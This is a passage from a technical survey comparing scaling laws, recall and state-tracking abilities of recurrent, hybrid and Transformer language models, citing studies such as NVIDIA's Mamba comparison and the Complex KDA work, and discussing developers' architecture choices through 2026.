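| Pure Gated DeltaNet | 1.080 | 0.795 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 1.077 | 0.799 | 0.717 | 0.669 |

Pure Mamba-2 starts slightly ahead of the Transformer and ends 5% behind, which is consistent with a shallower slope. However, most of the change comes at the last size, where the Transformer improves unusually sharply and gains on every other architecture. Pure Gated DeltaNet's lead over it falls from 3.3% to 0.7% in that step. Models of the same nominal size also have different actual parameter counts. The results do show that the choice of recurrent design matters, since at 1 billion parameters the gap between Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet is larger than the gap between Gated DeltaNet and attention.

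### Kimi Delta Attention with matched parameters

*Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares more closely matched models. Despite its name, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) is a recurrent layer. It refines Gated DeltaNet by letting each channel of the state decay at its own rate. Complex KDA also allows negative decay factors, so an update can rotate the state.

The team trained both versions, pure and as hybrids with attention in a quarter of the layers, alongside two Transformers. They used six model sizes from 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters and five training budgets from 6 to 50 billion tokens. They adjusted the width of the feed-forward layers to keep parameter counts within about 1% of each other at each size. The learning rates and batch sizes came from a study of Transformers by Ajroldi and colleagues, so any bias in tuning should favour the Transformers.

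Their scaling law has an extra exponent k:

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}$$

With the best split between parameters and tokens, the slope in compute is kαβ/(α+β). When Siems and colleagues let each architecture have its own E, their fitted parameters imply slopes from 0.092 to 0.106. The slopes again rise in the same order as the fitted values of E, which run from 1.09 to 1.25. When they fix E at 0.964, the estimate of Ajroldi and colleagues, the implied slopes of all six architectures are between 0.0839 and 0.0846. Over four orders of magnitude of compute, a difference that small changes the ratio between two architectures' values of L − E by only about 0.6%.

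This is the best evidence so far that pure recurrent models, hybrids and Transformers share a slope. It assumes a common E, which is reasonable if every architecture could reach the same limit with unlimited resources. The runs also stop at about 5 × 10^20 FLOPs. Still, the parameters that Beck and colleagues report for the same form of law imply a slope of 0.082 to 0.088 for xLSTM, which fits the pattern.

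The separate exponents for size and data are less settled. In the fit with a fixed E, KDA has a size exponent α of 0.53, against 0.43 for the stronger Transformer, and the intervals don't overlap. KDA gains more from added parameters and less from added data, and the two effects cancel in the compute slope. But in the Olmo fits, pure Gated DeltaNet, which is closely related to KDA, had a lower α than the Transformer.

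The studies therefore disagree about how to divide extra compute between parameters and data. The Olmo fits imply that recurrent models should use more of it for parameters than Transformers should, while the KDA fits imply that they should use more of it for data, as Poli and colleagues found for their hybrids.

The measured losses also let us check whether KDA's token savings grow with model size. The table shows how many times fewer tokens KDA needs to match the stronger Transformer trained on 50 billion tokens, estimated by interpolating between the measured token budgets.

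| Parameters | Pure KDA | KDA hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 47M | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 124M | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 302M | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 588M | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 983M | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1.7B | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The savings increase with model size up to 302 million parameters and then decrease, so results from only a few neighboring sizes could suggest either trend. At 1.7 billion parameters, the hybrid's saving is close to the 1.5-fold saving of Olmo Hybrid at 7 billion.

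The offset also depends on which Transformer is used as the baseline. At the largest size and budget, the plainer Transformer has a loss of 2.163 and pure KDA has a loss of 2.105. Normalising the queries and keys, as the stronger baseline does, lowers the Transformer's loss to 2.137 and removes 44% of KDA's lead.

### Why the exponents might be shared

Merrill and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for a common slope. They start from an earlier model in which predicting text consists of many separate tasks, a few common and most rare. The $k$-th most common task occurs with frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. A language model learns a task once it has seen enough examples and has enough spare parameters. Because it learns common tasks first, each further task lowers the loss by less, and the total loss follows a power law.

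They then suppose that an architecture can express only some of the tasks exactly. It can approximate the others, but needs more parameters or examples, or ends with a higher loss. A more expressive architecture learns more tasks with the same resources, which lowers the coefficients A and B and possibly E. The exponents are α for parameters and α/(α+1) for data, so they depend only on how often the tasks occur in the text.

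The evidence that expressiveness causes the offset is mixed. Hybrids can solve some formal problems that neither attention nor Gated DeltaNet is thought to solve alone, and they have lower loss. But when Merrill and colleagues removed a feature of Gated DeltaNet that helps it track changing states, the models scaled about equally well with and without it. Siems and colleagues similarly found that Complex KDA, which is more expressive than KDA, had nearly the same loss at the largest size and budget (2.106, against 2.105 for KDA).

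The prediction of equal exponents also depends on the assumption that rare tasks are as likely as common ones to be inexpressible. If an architecture failed more often on rare tasks, its gains would shrink faster as it grew, and its exponent could change.

Exponents seem to change in some cases. The classic LSTM had a much shallower slope than the Transformer, and Chen and colleagues raised the exponent by enlarging models during training. The finding of a common exponent therefore applies to modern recurrent layers and Transformers trained in similar ways, and it need not hold for every architecture or training method.

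## Does equal loss mean equal ability?

Because loss is an average over tokens, it can hide a weakness that affects only a few of them. If a model does 2 nats worse on the one token in a hundred that depends on recalling an exact earlier item, its average loss rises by only 0.02 nats, about as much as it can vary between random seeds. A small advantage on the other tokens would more than offset that. Two architectures can therefore follow the same scaling law but differ in ability.

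### NVIDIA's comparison at 8 billion parameters

*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) is the main controlled test of pure Mamba models. It compares a Transformer, a Mamba and a Mamba-2, each with a little over 8 billion parameters. The Transformer has 32 layers, and the other two have 56 because a Mamba layer is about half the size. All three were trained on the same text in sequences of 4,096 tokens, with the same batch size and learning rate. Smaller experiments had suggested that settings for Transformers also suit Mamba.

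After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, the Mamba models scored slightly higher than the Transformer on the average of five tests of common sense and school science. But on MMLU, with five solved examples in the prompt, the Transformer scored 46.3% and Mamba-2 scored 29.2%, where guessing gives 25%. A new Transformer and a new Mamba-2, each trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, scored much closer together, at 50.1% and 48.7%. Without the solved examples, the new Mamba-2 was ahead, at 47.3% to 45.7%.

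Waleffe and colleagues asked the MMLU questions in three formats to find out what had gone wrong at 1.1 trillion tokens. The standard prompt lists four answers and scores the model on the letter to which it gives the highest probability. The second format also lists the answers but scores the full text of each one. The third, called cloze, omits the list and compares the probabilities the model gives each answer after the question.

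| Format (1.1 trillion tokens) | Solved examples | Transformer | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers listed, model picks a letter | 0 | 38.3 | 28.6 | 28.9 |
| Answers listed, model picks a letter | 5 | 46.3 | 28.0 | 29.2 |
| Answers listed, model picks the text | 5 | 46.6 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Cloze | 0 | 37.3 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| Cloze | 5 | 39.2 | 39.3 | 38.2 |

The gap disappears in the cloze format, so the Mamba models had learned about as much as the Transformer. Waleffe and colleagues suggest that a pure Mamba model has trouble converting the information it has learned about each answer into a single letter. This difficulty is probably only part of the problem, because the Mamba models did almost as badly when they could answer with the full text of an option instead of its letter. Both formats they did badly on require choosing between options listed earlier in the prompt.

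More training did not fix the Mamba models' failures on a second test, Phonebook, in which a model must find one person's number in a list of names and phone numbers. The Transformer answered almost perfectly on prompts up to its training length of 4,096 tokens. Both Mamba models began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens, and the Mamba-2 trained on 3.5 trillion tokens still failed beyond about 1,000. Their wrong answers usually had several correct digits in the right places, so the models had kept an imprecise record of the entry.

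The longer runs also used four times the batch size and three times the peak learning rate, so comparing the two token budgets doesn't isolate the effect of more data. Because of the larger batches, the longer runs made about 20% fewer updates, and some of Mamba-2's improvement on MMLU may come from the new settings. The team tested only one model size, which is not enough to tell whether the recall gap grows or shrinks with scale. They also matched the models by size and data rather than by loss, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about models with equal loss.

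### Four attention layers

Waleffe and colleagues also trained a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers. They chose the share of attention layers based on trials with 130-million-parameter models, in which validation loss was lowest when about 8% of the layers were attention layers.

After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, the hybrid beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. Pure Mamba-2 beat the Transformer by 1.5 points on the same average, so more than half of the hybrid's lead doesn't depend on attention. Attention made a larger difference on recall. The hybrid solved the Phonebook recall task perfectly up to 5,500 tokens, beyond its training length.

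On five-shot MMLU, the hybrid trailed the Transformer early in training, matched it at about 1.5 trillion tokens and then led, finishing at 53.6%. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 1.5 trillion tokens is about nine times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, so a compute-optimal comparison at this size would have stopped while the Transformer was still ahead on this test.

With longer contexts, the results depend on the task. The team extended both models to 32,000 tokens and tested them on RULER, a set of synthetic retrieval and tracking tasks. The hybrid averaged 69.9 and the Transformer 56.5. Much of the difference comes from variable tracking, where the hybrid scored 79.9 and the Transformer, which tended to copy the answer from the example in the prompt, scored 0.35. Without that task, the hybrid's lead falls from 13.4 points to 7.9.

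HotpotQA's questions require facts from several documents. The Transformer scored 48.2 and the hybrid 41.9 on a version that padded the relevant paragraphs with random Wikipedia text. In RULER's version, which takes the padding from other HotpotQA questions, the hybrid led 38.5 to 35.0. Waleffe and colleagues suspect that irrelevant documents interfere with the Mamba-2 layers, perhaps because training had packed unrelated documents into one sequence.

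### How much can a fixed state hold?

A counting argument shows why recall must eventually fail in a pure recurrent model. A ten-digit phone number can take 10^10 values, so storing one takes about 33.2 bits. A book of n arbitrary numbers takes 33.2n bits, even if the model gets the names for free. A state of b bits can be in at most 2^b different conditions. If

$$33.2\,n > b$$

there are more possible books than conditions, so at least two different books leave the model in the same state. The model then gives the same answers for both, and at least one answer is wrong. A state of 1,000 bits can hold 30 phone numbers but not 31.

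An attention cache grows with the text, so it has no such limit. In NVIDIA's Transformer, each token adds 262,144 numbers to the cache. The state of the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 contains 58.7 million numbers in total, as many as the Transformer's cache holds after 224 tokens.

Still, 58.7 million numbers at 16 bits each make 940 million bits, enough in principle for 28 million phone numbers. Mamba-2 failed on phone books with fewer than a hundred entries. The bit count is a true upper limit, but these models fail far below it.

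One reason is that a matrix memory can't use its bits freely. The simplest kind, a linear-attention head of dimension d, is equivalent to a recurrent state of d² + d numbers (*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, 2026). With d = 128 and 16-bit numbers, that state has enough bits for about 7,950 phone numbers. But the head adds all its associations into one matrix, and it can read a value back without interference only if that value's key is orthogonal to the others. In 128 dimensions, at most 128 keys can be orthogonal to each other. Beyond that, associations start to interfere, which fits the partly correct phone numbers.

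The RULER results at 4,000 tokens fit this too. Pure Mamba-2 scored between 83 and 100 on the three tasks that hide a single item in the text, about as well as the Transformer. On the three tasks with many similar items, it scored 40, 14 and 6, while the Transformer scored 99.5, 94 and 58.

### Is capacity the real limit?

If a model sees the question first, it needs to store only one phone number, so capacity shouldn't matter. Waleffe and colleagues put the question first, and Mamba improved but still made mistakes on inputs within its training length. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz investigated why in *Beyond State Capacity* (October 2026). They used two Mamba-2 models, the one from the NVIDIA study and Codestral Mamba, a 7.3-billion-parameter model for code.

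Putting the word "target" in front of the entry that the NVIDIA model would have to recall more than doubled its accuracy on long phone books. The state is the same size with or without the word, so a lack of space can't explain the difference.

Yarden and colleagues then looked at the gates behind Mamba's selection. A high gate value writes the current token and mostly erases the old content, while a low value preserves the old content. They ran each prompt with and without the flag. When they copied the gate values for the ten digits of the right number from the flagged run into the unflagged one, accuracy rose almost to the flagged level. Copying in the other direction removed the benefit of the flag. Multiplying the gates for those digits by a constant could push accuracy close to 100% or close to zero.

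The gates go wrong because the signal that a token matters reaches them too late. Each layer computes its gates only from its representation of the current token, so that representation must already contain the signal. Yarden and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect it at each layer. The signal appeared within one or two layers with the flag, but without the flag it took nearly ten layers to develop fully and several more to reach the gates. By then, the text had already passed through some of the layers that matter most for storing the number.

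This is good evidence that Mamba-2 has a problem with timing as well as capacity, but the capacity limit remains. The interventions rely on knowing which ten digits matter, which a model that sees the question last can't know while reading them. The experiments also cover only Mamba-2 and one artificial task. The distinction matters for scaling because the two problems have different remedies. Only a larger state can raise the capacity limit, whereas better training or a different gate design might correct the timing. Yarden and colleagues don't establish whether the training or the gate design is at fault.

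### Recall and state tracking

Recurrent models also have abilities that Transformers lack. Merrill and colleagues trained a small Transformer, a pure Gated DeltaNet and a hybrid on three kinds of short program. In the recall task, the program defines a list of bits and the model must give the value at one position. In the state-tracking task, the program repeatedly swaps the values of five variables and the model must give the final value of one. In the third task, which combines the first two, the program swaps positions, then looks up the bit at one of them.

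On recall, the Transformer and the hybrid were perfect or nearly so. Gated DeltaNet was right 83% of the time with 64 bits and 68% with 128, where guessing gives 50%. Eight 16-bit numbers could hold all 128 bits, so Gated DeltaNet again failed well below its bit limit. On state tracking, Gated DeltaNet and the hybrid stayed almost perfect, while the Transformer's accuracy dropped quickly as the number of swaps grew. Only the hybrid solved the combined task at every length.

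The task is hard for a Transformer because the swaps have to happen in order. A recurrent layer can apply them one at a time as it reads, but a Transformer has a fixed number of layers however many swaps there are. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no fixed-depth Transformer can solve this task at every length. Recurrence alone isn't enough, because the original Mamba has the same theoretical limit as the Transformer. Merrill and colleagues used a version of Gated DeltaNet whose update has negative eigenvalues, so it can reverse the sign of part of the state, which lets the layer carry out a swap.

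Without that feature, the pure model's accuracy on state tracking fell to 22% with 128 swaps, close to the 20% expected from guessing, and the hybrid's fell to 36%. Yet removing the feature barely changed the loss in the scaling experiments. This is the clearest case of nearly equal loss with unequal ability, although the small models in the state-tracking test trained directly on the programs, so their results may not reflect what a language model learns from ordinary text. Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 all omit the feature.

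Olmo Hybrid shows that a full-size model can have a lower loss than another without scoring higher on every benchmark. It finished pretraining with a lower loss than Olmo 3 and was 3.7 points ahead on mathematics, but 2.5 points behind on code. After a further stage of training on selected data, it led in all five areas tested, including code. When both models were extended to long contexts by the same method, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9 on RULER at 64,000 tokens, against 70.9 for Olmo 3, but was 3 points behind at 4,000 tokens.

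### What developers have chosen

By late 2026, many developers had adopted hybrids, but no leading open model relied on recurrence alone. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classified 58 publicly documented releases up to 22 September 2026. It counted no hybrids among the six releases from 2022 and 2023, 9 among the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 among the 27 from 2026. Its definition of a hybrid also covers models that have no recurrent layers but mix full attention with attention over a local window.

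Five of the eleven high-performing open models listed by Tan and colleagues have recurrent layers: Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and three versions of Qwen3.8. All five use about three recurrent layers for each attention layer, the same ratio as Olmo Hybrid and the earlier Qwen3-Next. The recurrent layers are Gated DeltaNet in the Qwen models and Kimi Delta Attention in the other two. Of the remaining six models, K2-Horizon uses full attention in every layer, and the rest restrict or compress attention. All eleven can still look up individual earlier tokens. Tan and colleagues point out that the ranking doesn't show that any of these designs caused a model's quality, because the models also differ in size and training.

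By contrast, the Chinese company MiniMax returned to using only full attention in M2, after combining it with a form of linear attention in MiniMax-Text-01 and M1. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (MiniMax, October 2025), M2's pretraining lead, Haohai Sun, explains that the earlier hybrid had matched full attention on standard benchmarks such as MMLU, then showed clear deficits in multi-step reasoning at a larger scale. The team found substitute tests for that weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but could not be sure that those tests would predict performance in still larger models.

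Sun also gave practical reasons. Linear attention was more sensitive to low numerical precision, and its software was less mature. Providers reuse stored computation when prompts begin with the same text, and a new architecture would have to support that too.

MiniMax's experience suggests that equal performance at small scale can be misleading, but its published measurements, in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), compare full attention with a hybrid that uses sliding windows, not linear attention. The two scored almost the same on MMLU, 85.5 and 85.6. On a RULER task that asks for the most common words in a text, both scored 99 at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens full attention scored 90 and the hybrid 72.

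M2 returned to full attention, but M3, released in June 2026, uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A small indexing component scores the earlier text in blocks of 128 tokens and selects 16 blocks, and the layer attends only to those. In a test on a 109-billion-parameter model, this matched ordinary attention on benchmarks and needed 28 times less attention compute per token at a context of one million tokens. The full cache stays in memory, so M3 keeps access to every earlier token but lacks the fixed-size state of a recurrent model.
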